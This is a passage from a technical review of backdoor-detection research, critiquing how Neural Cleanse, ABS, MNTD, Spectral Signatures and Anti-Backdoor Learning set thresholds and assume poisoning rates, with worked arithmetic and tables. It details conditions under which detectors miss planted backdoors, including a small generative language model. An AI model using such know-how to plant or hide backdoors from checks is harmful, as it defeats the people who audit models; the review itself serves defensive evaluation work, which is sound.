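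A count of 12 out of 18 treats a fall from 100% to 95% the same as a fall from 100% to 0%. Yan and colleagues don't state how many models they used to calculate each percentage. The default and less intensive figures are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 models per cell, and the more intensive figures would fit 30. If so, a five-point fall represents a single model, and a new set of seeds could reverse it. Five of the 12 falls under less intensive training are of ten points or less, compared with only one of the 12 under more intensive training. The evidence against the detectors comes mainly from the many large falls.

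Some of the worst results came under the default training recipe. PICCOLO caught at most 5% of the backdoored SST-2 models trained this way, although it had caught 81% in TrojAI, which is also a sentiment task. The meta-classifier caught 5% with the word trigger. Departing from the default sometimes helped. More intensive training raised PICCOLO's detection rate on SST-2 with the word trigger from 5% to 93%. A detector's accuracy under one recipe is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under another, which may be higher or lower.

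These percentages cover only backdoored models. Without the matching false-alarm rates for clean SST-2 and HSOL models, a reader can't tell whether a detector that catches 33% does better than one that flags a third of all models at random.

Smaller experiments on other models mostly gave similar results. On Llama 3.2 1B, the only generative model in the study, the meta-classifier caught 77% of backdoored models after default training, 17% after less intensive training and 7% after more intensive training. That model is tiny by current standards, and the two trigger-inversion detectors don't apply to it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only four models, two datasets, three kinds of trigger and one attack goal, misclassification. They left out larger models because this kind of test takes hundreds of trained checkpoints, and they also left out attacks that edit weights directly.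 They suggest training the meta-classifier and setting detection thresholds on models trained in more varied ways, but didn't test this.

### What authors need to disclose about their attacked models

A defense paper should give the full training recipe for each attacked model, including the starting weights, regularization, preprocessing and stopping rule, which authors tend to leave out. The stopping rule is especially important because it affects the loss at the trigger, which trigger inversion depends on. Yan and colleagues ended default training once ASR reached 70%, which kept that loss from falling further. Another group could match the learning rate and poisoning rate but train for a fixed number of epochs, and so test a different kind of backdoor.

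Authors should also say whether they copied the recipe from earlier work, searched for the strongest attack, or searched for the attack that hurts their defense most, because a low ASR after the defense means something different in each case. They need to report how many separately trained models each percentage is based on. If they train a detector on other models, or use other models to set its threshold, they also need to give those models' recipes so that readers can see whether the test models' recipes fall in the same range.

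Disclosing a training recipe is no substitute for testing others. A complete account of the 2018 face network would have let others rebuild it and get 0% again, but the second sunglasses network would still have been a surprise. When a defense is aimed at an attacker who controls training, authors should test at least one recipe on each side of the default. If they can test only one recipe, they should state it next to the result.

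## Neural Cleanse and its fixed detection threshold

PICCOLO and DBS, the trigger-inversion detectors that Yan and colleagues tested, search for triggers in text. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) had already done this for images. It computes a number for each label and reports a backdoor if the number exceeds 2 and the label's trigger is unusually small. Later researchers kept this rule but changed the network, the dataset or the attack, and often got much worse results.

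### From masks to a verdict

Neural Cleanse uses the finished model and some correctly labeled clean images to look for a label that takes an unusually small change to reach. If the trigger is a small white square, changing a few pixels is enough to make the model assign the target label to any image. Making it assign some other label to every image should take a much larger change.

1. The defender picks a label y and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it), and the pattern supplies the new colors. An image x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
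2. The search minimizes, over the clean images,

   loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

   where f is the suspect model and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or the mask size. The first term is low when the altered images land in y. The second penalizes large masks, and λ sets how heavily.
3. The defender repeats the search for every label and gets one mask size for each.
4. The defender computes each label's anomaly index:

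   index = |mask size − median mask size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index exceeds 2.

The mask size depends on the search as well as on the model. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during each run so that the mask kept redirecting more than 99% of the clean images. Changing the λ schedule, the number of steps or the starting point can change the mask size.

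### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made the first four in the table with BadNets. Liu and colleagues supplied the last two, made with their Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons in a trained network. GTSRB is a German traffic-sign dataset.

| Backdoored model | Labels | Layers | Trigger | ASR (%) | Clean labels wrongly flagged |
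| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 4 | 4×4 pixels | 99.9 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 4×4 pixels | 97.4 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 8 | 5×5 pixels | 97.2 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 16 | 24×24 pixels | 97.0 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 16 | 7% of the image | 99.9 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 16 | 7% of the image | 97.6 | 0 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models all stayed below 2. Any cut-off between 2 and 3 would have classified every model the same way, so these results give no reason to choose 2 over another value in that range. The comparison also used only five different clean models, because the two Trojan models started from the same one.

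Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate until ASR passed 95%, so all the backdoors were strong. They report rates of 10% to 20% of the training data in the text, while their list of training settings has 10% for all four BadNets models.

Wang and colleagues also tested the detector's limits on GTSRB. It began to miss the backdoor once the trigger grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, and became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. In the second experiment, the search still found a smaller mask for every backdoored label than for the clean ones, but the outlier rule failed because so many small masks were no longer unusual. Detecting a trigger that works only on images from certain classes requires a modified search over pairs of labels, which they tried on MNIST.

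### A worked example

Suppose a ten-label model gives nine ordinary mask sizes, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68 and 70, and one suspect size of 30. (These numbers are invented.) The median is 60.5. The distances from it, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 30.5, so MAD is 5. The suspect's index is

30.5 / (1.4826 × 5) = 4.1

and Neural Cleanse flags it.

Now suppose another optimization run on the same model stops at a mask size of 47 for the suspect label. The median and MAD don't change, but the index falls to 13.5 / 7.41 = 1.8, so the model passes as clean even though the suspect label still has the smallest mask of the ten. With the other nine masks fixed, the verdict changes at a mask size of about 45.7.

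Whether Neural Cleanse flags a label also depends on the masks of the other labels. If the suspect stays at 47 but the clean label at 65 comes out at 63 instead, MAD drops from 5 to 4. The suspect's index then rises to 2.3, and Neural Cleanse now flags it.

### Does a cut-off of 2 mean 95% confidence?

Wang and colleagues justify the cut-off by assuming a normal distribution, and write that a value with an index above 2 then has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The 95% is the share of ordinary values that lie within two standard deviations of the center. It isn't the probability that a flagged label has a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are.

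Neural Cleanse also tests every label, and one flagged label is enough to condemn the model. Only small masks count, so under the normal assumption the chance of a false alarm is about 2.3% per label. If the labels are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean model with K labels is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^K

The calculated false-alarm rate for clean models is 21% with ten labels, 63% with 43 and 90% with 100. Suppose a defender scans 1,000 ten-label models, of which ten have backdoors, and catches all ten. Neural Cleanse would also flag about 204 of the 990 clean models, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

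The original tests show that real mask sizes don't closely follow a normal distribution. In the clean YouTube Face model, about 29 of the 1,283 labels should have fallen below the cut-off by chance, but none did. In the backdoored model for the same task, 23 clean labels (1.8%) fell below it, which is close to the rate expected under a normal distribution. The false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 2 therefore varies between models.

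There are several reasons to expect such departures. Mask sizes can't be negative, and Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that their distribution is asymmetric. They cite later work showing that MAD also works on asymmetric distributions, but that work supports MAD as a measure of spread and doesn't justify the 95% figure. Some clean labels are easier to reach than others, which is how Wang and colleagues explain their false positives. The labels also share one network and one set of clean images, so their mask sizes are unlikely to be independent. With ten labels, MAD is also a rough estimate, as the worked example showed.

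The 21% and 63% figures are best read as a check on the stated justification. Measuring the actual false-alarm rate requires testing many clean models of the kind the defender expects to scan.

### Two classes and very deep networks

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the target label has the smallest mask, because the label's anomaly index may stay below 2. A different threshold might help in that case. If the target's mask is no smaller than the others, the search has failed and no threshold on mask size will identify the right label. Misses on very large triggers, or on models with many backdoored labels, are a separate case because Wang and colleagues had already named these as limits.

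Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that the threshold can never flag a model with two labels. Such a model gives two mask sizes, which lie equally far from their median. That distance is also the MAD, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse would pass the model even if the masks measured 5 and 500. This case arguably lies outside the method's assumptions, because Wang and colleagues assumed that most labels are uninfected, which isn't true when one of two labels has a backdoor. Three labels can also be too few. Mask sizes of 5, 60 and 90 give the smallest one an index of only 1.2.

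Qiu and colleagues then used the original code to test four large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained one clean model and one with a backdoor. The triggers covered 3.5% of the image, well within the sizes that Wang and colleagues had detected. ASR was above 99% in every backdoored model.

| Network | Layers | Flagged on CIFAR-10 | Flagged on GTSRB |
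| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 19 | backdoored model only | both models |
| ResNet101 | 101 | neither | both models |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | neither | neither |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | neither | neither |

Neural Cleanse detected three of the eight backdoored models and incorrectly flagged two of the eight clean ones. Both false alarms occurred on GTSRB, which has 43 labels, and none on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the higher false-alarm rate calculated for GTSRB, but four clean models per dataset is a very small sample.

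The five misses look mostly like failures of the search. As the networks got deeper, the recovered patterns looked less like the trigger and more like ordinary features of the target class. The gap between the clean and backdoored models' indices also shrank, so even a better threshold could do little to separate them. The number of parameters can't be the cause, because VGG19 has more parameters than ResNeXt152. But Qiu and colleagues didn't try a longer search or another schedule for λ, so it is unclear whether the method itself fails on deeper networks or only its default settings do. They also don't state the poisoning rate or the training recipe for these networks.

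### The same problem in ABS and MNTD

Qiu and colleagues also reran two other detectors that rely on a cut-off. ABS, which assumes that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor, reconstructs a trigger from suspicious neurons and flags the model if this trigger succeeds on more than 88% of inputs, the threshold set in the released code.

Qiu and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with poisoning rates measured as a share of the whole training set. ABS detected the backdoors at a poisoning rate of 50% but missed them at 11%, although the attack success rate was still above 99%. The scores at 11% and 1.5% were close to those of clean models, so lowering the cut-off would mainly have added false alarms. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a lower poisoning rate spreads the backdoor over many neurons, which would violate the detector's main assumption. They also point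 out that the original ABS paper lists poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but reports only one score, so readers can't tell which rate it belongs to.

Even clean models scored differently depending on the architecture. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, a clean VGG16 scored 0.58 and a clean ResNet18 scored 0.21. One cut-off seems unlikely to suit both.

MNTD is a meta-classifier, like the one Yan and colleagues tested, but it classifies a model by its outputs on selected inputs. Its developers trained it on thousands of small models and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. AUC is computed without a threshold, but a defender needs one to classify a single suspect model. The released code sets the threshold at the median score of the test models, half of which have backdoors, and a real defender has no such collection.

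Qiu and colleagues instead used the median of the training models' scores as the cut-off, and accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5%, no better than guessing. The training medians ranged from −4.7 to 0.03, while the test medians ranged from 1.6 to 17.4, so the cut-off didn't carry over to the test models. This problem was not visible from the high AUC.

MNTD's ranking itself broke down when the training recipe changed. Training the clean CIFAR-10 test models for eight epochs instead of four lowered AUC from 96% to 50% for patch triggers. Changing only the clean models isn't quite fair, because the two groups then differ in more than the backdoor. In a better-matched test, Qiu and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG11 models for 50 epochs each and got an AUC of 43%. When they trained the clean models for 100 epochs, AUC fell to 13%, so clean models usually scored higher than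 backdoored ones. MNTD seems to have learned largely to recognize well-trained models.

### Vision transformers

Qiu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Raj, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *We must protect the Transformers*, rewrote Neural Cleanse in PyTorch and ran it on six architectures. ViT and DeiT are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with self-attention. ConViT and the Compact Transformer combine self-attention with convolution. The table gives the anomaly index of the backdoored models.

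| Architecture | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6-layer convolutional network | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| DeiT | wrong label | 1.31 |
| ViT | wrong label | 1.71 |

On GTSRB, the search failed for both pure transformers because another label's mask was about as small as the target's or smaller. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to classify. A cut-off of 1.2 would have caught both models if the target still had the smallest mask, but Raj and colleagues report no indices for clean models, so the number of false alarms at that cut-off is unknown.

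Their other measurements also suggest that the problem lies in the search. In the small convolutional network, the target label's mask was clearly the smallest after a third of the run. In ViT and DeiT, several labels had very small masks, some of them smaller than the target's. Raj and colleagues also ranked neurons by how strongly each responded to the real trigger and to the recovered one. At the end of the search, the two top-100 lists overlapped by 59% in the convolutional network and by 15% in ViT. They suspect that processing images in patches hides the trigger from a search over single pixels, but their evidence for this is preliminary, and they call the study work in progress.

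Four of the eight successes lie between 2.17 and 2.21, whereas all six backdoored models in the original paper's main test exceeded 3. One of the four is a ResNet-18, a standard network for testing defenses. Raj and colleagues report only one value per model, so it is quite possible that a second search would have put some of these four below 2.

### Ten poisoned models without clean ones

In a case study, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Unicorn has no MNIST results because it would need changes to handle grayscale images. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different architectures but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed to push any image toward the target label. On average, detection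 worked slightly better on ResNet18 than on other networks.

On MNIST, Narcissus had an ASR below 0.2% and AdvDoor stayed below 6%. Those models barely had a backdoor to find, as Abad and colleagues say in a footnote, so missing them wasn't a failure.

On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus did work, its ASR ranged from 47% on a vision transformer to 84% on ResNet-18. This could explain why Neural Cleanse missed the attack, since it looks for a mask that redirects more than 99% of images. If the real trigger works on only half of them, the mask has to grow to redirect the rest, which makes it about as large as the mask for a clean label. Abad and colleagues also classify the Narcissus trigger as specific to each image. If so, the attack violates an assumption of Neural Cleanse, which searches for one pattern that works on every image. Abad and colleagues don't report mask sizes, which would help to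 decide between these explanations.

Their account of the case study mentions no clean models. Under the normal assumption, Neural Cleanse would flag 90% of clean models with 100 labels, so a detection on CIFAR-100 means little without the false-alarm rate for comparable clean models. The actual rate was probably much lower, because otherwise Neural Cleanse would have flagged most of the Narcissus models by accident.

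### Quantized models

Developers often quantize a network before they deploy it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, asked whether backdoor defenses still work after quantization. They trained one backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, poisoning 10% of each training set using BadNets with a 3×3 white square as the trigger. They tested five defenses at 32-bit, 8-bit and simulated 4-bit precision.

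With 8-bit quantization, Neural Cleanse went from two detections out of two to none. The other four defenses had detected nothing even at full precision. The paper's headline finding that quantization reduces the detection rate of all five defenses to 0% therefore reflects a change in Neural Cleanse alone.

The other four results may be due to the protocol, which gave each defense only the model and clean data. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in a training set, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs, so they would find nothing in clean data. The remaining defense was a version of fine-pruning, a repair method that Pandey and Ye turned into a detector. It flags a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons are inactive.

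For Neural Cleanse, they published mask sizes on CIFAR-10. The last column applies the original formula to them.

| Precision | CA (%) | ASR (%) | Target's mask | Median mask | MAD | Target's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 90.8 | 99.8 | 215.6 | 282.1 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| 8-bit | 90.8 | 99.8 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0 | undefined |
| 4-bit | 52.7 | 91.0 | 222.9 | 246.1 | 33.9 | 0.5 |

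At 8 bits, every label had the same mask size, so the index is zero divided by zero. Pandey and Ye suggest that quantization creates flat regions and jumps in the loss, which lead every search to the same poor solution. A simpler explanation is that the quantized model passed no gradient back to the mask. If so, only the penalty on mask size acted, and it is the same for every label. This is quite plausible because Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which is meant for running finished models rather than training them. Either way, the search failed, so there was no valid index to compare with the threshold.

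At 4 bits, at least one clean label had a smaller mask (189.5) than the target label, so no threshold would have picked out the right label. But this model had also lost 38 points of clean accuracy, and a defender who checked it would be unlikely to deploy it. On GTSRB, 4-bit quantization reduced clean accuracy by less than half a point, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor.

Even the 32-bit detection on CIFAR-10 is less reliable than it appears. The real trigger covers nine pixels, or 27 values across the three color channels, but the search returned a mask of size 215.6. On the original GTSRB model, Wang and colleagues recovered a mask of size 14.7 for a 16-pixel trigger. They adjusted λ during the run. Pandey and Ye list a λ of 0.01 and 1,000 steps per label, and don't mention any such adjustment. Their search may therefore have stopped far from the smallest mask and still produced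 an index above 2.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization. In the scenario they describe, the defender receives the full-precision model and quantizes it afterwards, so this requires no extra work. Someone who receives only the 8-bit file would need a search that works without the full-precision model's gradients.

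## Spectral Signatures and Anti-Backdoor Learning: settings that assume a poisoning rate

Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model. A defender who trains the model can instead look for poisoned examples in the training data. Spectral Signatures and ABL both rank the examples by how suspicious they look and treat a preset number or share from the top as poisoned. The right amount depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. Spectral Signatures needs a guess at or above the true number of poisoned examples, and ABL needs one below it.

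### How Spectral Signatures works

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider an attacker who adds images with a small mark and the wrong label to one class, such as marked airplanes labeled "bird". The later layers of a trained network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features. Since the mark is a strong clue to the label, training should amplify it and move the marked airplanes' features away from those of the real birds.

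1. The defender trains a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each class, the defender computes the features R(x) of every image and subtracts their mean, R̂.
3. The defender finds the top right singular vector v of these centered features, which is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Each image gets the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
5. The defender removes the 1.5·ε images with the highest scores from the class, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
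6. The defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Tran and colleagues don't explain the factor of 1.5. It presumably allows for poisoned images that rank slightly below the top.

Suppose a class has 5,000 images. If the defender assumes 50 are poisoned but 500 are, step 5 removes 75, so at least 425 poisoned images remain even if the ranking is perfect. The backdoor would probably still work, because 250 poisoned images gave an ASR of 74% to 99.8% in the original tests. If the defender assumes 500 are poisoned but only 50 are, step 5 removes 750 images, at least 700 of them clean. The algorithm repeats the removal for every label because the defender doesn't know which class is the target, so with ten classes it would discard 7,500 images to remove 50 poisoned ones.

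### What the original tests assumed

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adding 250 and then 500 poisoned images for each. They call these rates 5% and 10%, relative to the 5,000 images in the target class, but the poisoned images make up only about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set. The table shows three of the backdoors. Its last column shows how often a network trained on clean data puts the same marked images in the target class.

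| Target class | Poisoned images added | ASR before (%) | Poisoned images left | ASR after (%) | Clean network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In 20 of the 36 runs, the defense removed every poisoned image. ASR after retraining was never more than 1.5 points above the clean network's rate. The defense missed the most poisoned images when the backdoor was weak, but too few remained to restore the backdoor. CA stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the formula sets the number of images to remove at about 7,500 in the 500-image runs. On CIFAR-10, guessing a high poisoning rate seems to do little harm.

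The tables give a single ε for each run, which is the number of images that Tran and colleagues poisoned. The defense seems to have received this number, so the results measure how well it works when the estimate of the number of poisoned images is exactly right.

On a dataset with smaller classes, the formula can remove entire classes even when the defender guesses the poisoning rate exactly. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 500 images, or 1% of the set, the formula removes 750 images per class, which is more than any of the other 99 classes contains.

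### The 85th percentile

Later researchers have removed a fixed share of each class. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which documents an earlier edition of the benchmark, lists a cut-off at the 85th percentile. This removes the top 15% of each class, which amounts to assuming that 10% of the class is poisoned.

They kept this setting at all poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the whole dataset. A dirty-label attacker usually picks images at random from all classes and gives them the target label. On CIFAR-10, the arithmetic is then as follows:

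| Poisoning rate (whole set) | Poisoned images | Images with the target label | Removed from that class | Fewest poisoned images left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5,045 | 757 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 | 5,450 | 818 | 0 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,250 | 1,088 | 1,412 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 9,500 | 1,425 | 3,575 |

At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, even a perfect ranking would leave well over a thousand poisoned images. Above a rate of about 1.7%, the cut-off is too small to remove them all. At these higher rates, a high ASR therefore can't show whether the features separated poisoned images from clean ones, because the default setting would have failed either way.

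In the 2024 benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that ASR under Spectral Signatures mostly rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that the defense misses more poisoned images at higher rates. The table fits this explanation, but ASR also rose without any defense, so the trend alone is weak evidence for it.

The "10%" in the original paper and the "10%" in the benchmark are percentages of different totals, so the number of poisoned images differs by a factor of ten. A reader who overlooks this could easily conclude that the defense had failed to reproduce.

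### A generous cut-off with a bad ranking

Removing more images doesn't help if the poisoned ones don't rank near the top. In a test reported in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the target class contained 100 poisoned images, and the default cut-off selected 135. The defense was also told which class to examine, which a real defender would not know. It still found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair. The poisoned images were probably hard to detect because their features were close to those of the clean images in the target class.

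The theory behind Spectral Signatures also depends on the poisoning rate. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

‖difference between the group means‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is now the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a bound on the variance of each group in any direction. At a share of 10%, the squared distance has to be at least 60σ². At 1%, it has to be 600σ². This is a sufficient condition, and the method may work at smaller distances. But a small poisoned group contributes little to the total variance, so the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the trigger. A better guess for ε can't correct that.

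SPECTRE, a successor to Spectral Signatures, uses estimates of the mean and covariance that are less sensitive to outliers, but it still requires an assumption about what share of the data is poisoned. As analyzed in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), its filter removes at most 1.5 times the assumed share.

### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

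*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) introduced ABL, a 100-epoch training procedure that uses the fact that loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. The same six researchers also developed NAD.

1. For the first 20 epochs, the defender trains with the loss sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and γ is a floor of 0.5. When an example's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples tend to stay near the floor, while poisoned ones fall through it.
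2. The defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
3. For 60 epochs, the defender trains normally on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, the defender minimizes the loss on the remaining examples minus the loss on the isolated ones, so the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

The third step appears only in the paper's appendix. In the main equation, unlearning starts right after epoch 20, so someone who implemented ABL from it would unlearn for 80 epochs instead of 20. The appendix gives a learning rate of 0.0001 for unlearning, and the 2022 benchmark used 0.0005.

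The loss floor strongly affects how many of the isolated images are poisoned. When Li and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 with a 10% BadNets poisoning rate, only 26% of the isolated images were poisoned. With a floor of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, all of them were.

Li and colleagues write that the defender has no prior knowledge of the proportion of poisoned examples, but they later assume that the isolation share is much smaller than this proportion. That assumption requires some knowledge of the proportion, namely a lower bound.

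Their main tests satisfy that assumption, because all ten attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. They also varied the poisoning rate while keeping the isolation share at 1%. The table gives ASR after ABL on CIFAR-10, in percent. (Dynamic is an attack whose trigger changes from image to image.)

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
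| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trojan | 3.2 | 3.8 | 16.1 | 29.3 |
| Blended | 8.6 | 16.2 | 27.3 | 62.3 |
| Dynamic | 13.4 | 18.5 | 25.7 | 69.4 |

ABL worked best at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the isolation share was no longer smaller than that rate. The results for these attacks therefore give no evidence that the isolation share must be smaller. But the tests include no poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, and they omit the two clean-label attacks, SIG and LC, at 50% and 70%.

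### Is 10% the whole target class?

The benchmark result for ABL against LC falls in that gap. ABL isolated only clean images at a 5% poisoning rate and only poisoned images at 10%.

Wu and colleagues apply the poisoning rate to the whole dataset, so the favorable result comes from a training set in which all 5,000 target-class images carry the trigger. The unfavorable result comes from a set in which half of them do.

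Clean accuracy in the 2022 benchmark supports this reading. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and got 96.6% accuracy without poisoning. With 10% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 96.5% for Blended and 96.3% for SSBA, another dirty-label attack, but only 86.9% for LC and 87.0% for SIG. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose about ten points. Networks that had never seen an unaltered image of the class might well misclassify them all.

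An attack that makes a classifier fail on one class in ten would be hard to hide from a user who checks accuracy by class. The 10% condition is therefore unrealistic for a clean-label attack, and the 5% condition is already extreme.

The poisoning rate doesn't fully explain the failure at 5%, though. Li and colleagues ran ABL against LC at 1%, and ASR fell from 54.4% to 0%. If fewer poisoned images always made isolation harder, ABL should have failed at 1% too. The two groups used different networks, WRN-16-1 and PreAct-ResNet18, and perhaps different trigger strengths. Li and colleagues also used no data augmentation while isolating examples. Wu and colleagues found that networks sometimes learn BadNets images more slowly than clean ones, and suspect that augmentation disturbs the small patch.

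The two groups may not mean the same thing by 10%. Li and colleagues write that they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with each attack, which for LC would again mean the whole target class. Yet their network reached a CA of 89.0% after ABL, compared with 89.1% for one trained on clean data without ABL. That is surprising if the poisoned training set contained no unaltered images of the target class. For clean-label attacks, the 10% may have been a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set, but the paper doesn't say so.

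Chance could also have contributed. In the 2022 benchmark, Wu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds and found that ASR under ABL varied widely at low poisoning rates. They traced this to the isolation step, which picked out poisoned images very unreliably. The 2024 paper reports only one count for each poisoning rate, so it isn't clear whether another seed would also have isolated 500 clean images at 5%.

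Architecture matters as well, even for BadNets. The 2022 supplement reports ABL with a floor of 0.5 and a 3×3 patch:

| Network and dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | CA before (%) | CA after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 94.8 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| VGG-19, GTSRB | 94.5 | 42.8 | 96.1 | 70.2 |

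Four other floors between 0.1 and 1.7 didn't fix the failure on VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, ASR stayed above 90% with each of them, and on GTSRB they reduced CA to 0.48%. Li and colleagues had tested other networks when they concluded that the floor can be chosen flexibly.

### When is a bound on the poisoning rate fair?

An upper bound on the poisoning rate is easiest to justify when the defender knows where the data came from. If 2% of a dataset comes from unknown contributors and the rest is trustworthy, at most 2% is poisoned. A company that buys the whole dataset from one supplier has no such bound.

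An attacker also has reason to keep the poisoning rate low. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that a large poisoned share damages performance on clean data, while a small one weakens the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' runs without a defense, the four attacks in the table above gave a CA of 82% to 85% at a 10% poisoning rate and 66% to 75% at 50%. A user would probably notice the drop at 50%, but without a clean model for comparison could easily miss the drop of four to seven points at 10%. This argument therefore supports a bound below 50%, which is too loose for choosing a cut-off.

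Spectral Signatures also needs the bound for each class, because the poisoning rate can be low for the whole set but high in one class. With a dirty-label attack on 1% of the data, about 9% of the images with the target label are poisoned on CIFAR-10 and about 50% on CIFAR-100. A cutoff at the 85th percentile removes 15% of the images in a class, which is more than enough to cover the poisoned share on CIFAR-10 but would leave most of the poisoned images in place on CIFAR-100.

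ABL assumes a lower bound on the poisoning rate, which is much harder to justify. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks reached nearly 100% ASR on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. For models trained on program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports 100% ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%. The dataset may also contain no poison at all, in which case everything ABL isolates is clean. That mistake did little harm in the original tests, where ABL lowered CA on clean CIFAR-10 from 89.1% to 88.4%. Isolating the wrong images from a poisoned dataset is worse, because the backdoor survives and the defender has no warning.

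### Alternatives to guessing the rate

Some authors report results over a range of settings. Li and colleagues varied ABL's isolation share from 1% to 20% and found that larger shares lowered both ASR and CA. They judged that shares below 5% worked reasonably well. A follow-up, *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), varied the share treated as clean from 50% to 90% against nine attacks. Larger clean subsets gave somewhat higher CA but much higher ASR, and even fewer than five poisoned images in the clean subset raised ASR noticeably.

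Such sweeps show how much a wrong guess harms results, but a defender can't use them to choose a setting, since a defender can't observe ASR. They are more informative when they also vary the poisoning rate, because a share that is safe at 10% poisoning may fail at 5%.

DBD and ASD, two defenses that act during training, instead cautiously treat half of the dataset as poisoned. This covers any poisoning rate up to 50% if the images are ranked well by suspicion, but it also flags many clean images. DBD limits the loss of training data by discarding only the labels of suspect images and continuing to train on the images themselves.

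The 2024 follow-up to ABL also starts with a cautious split, then gradually refines the suspect part. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) likewise builds its isolated set in stages, using a method called PIPD. PIPD found every poisoned image for all attacks except Refool, where it missed some and wrongly flagged 0.42% of clean images. Against BadNets, it separated poisoned from clean images perfectly even when 80% of its initial "poisoned" subset was clean.

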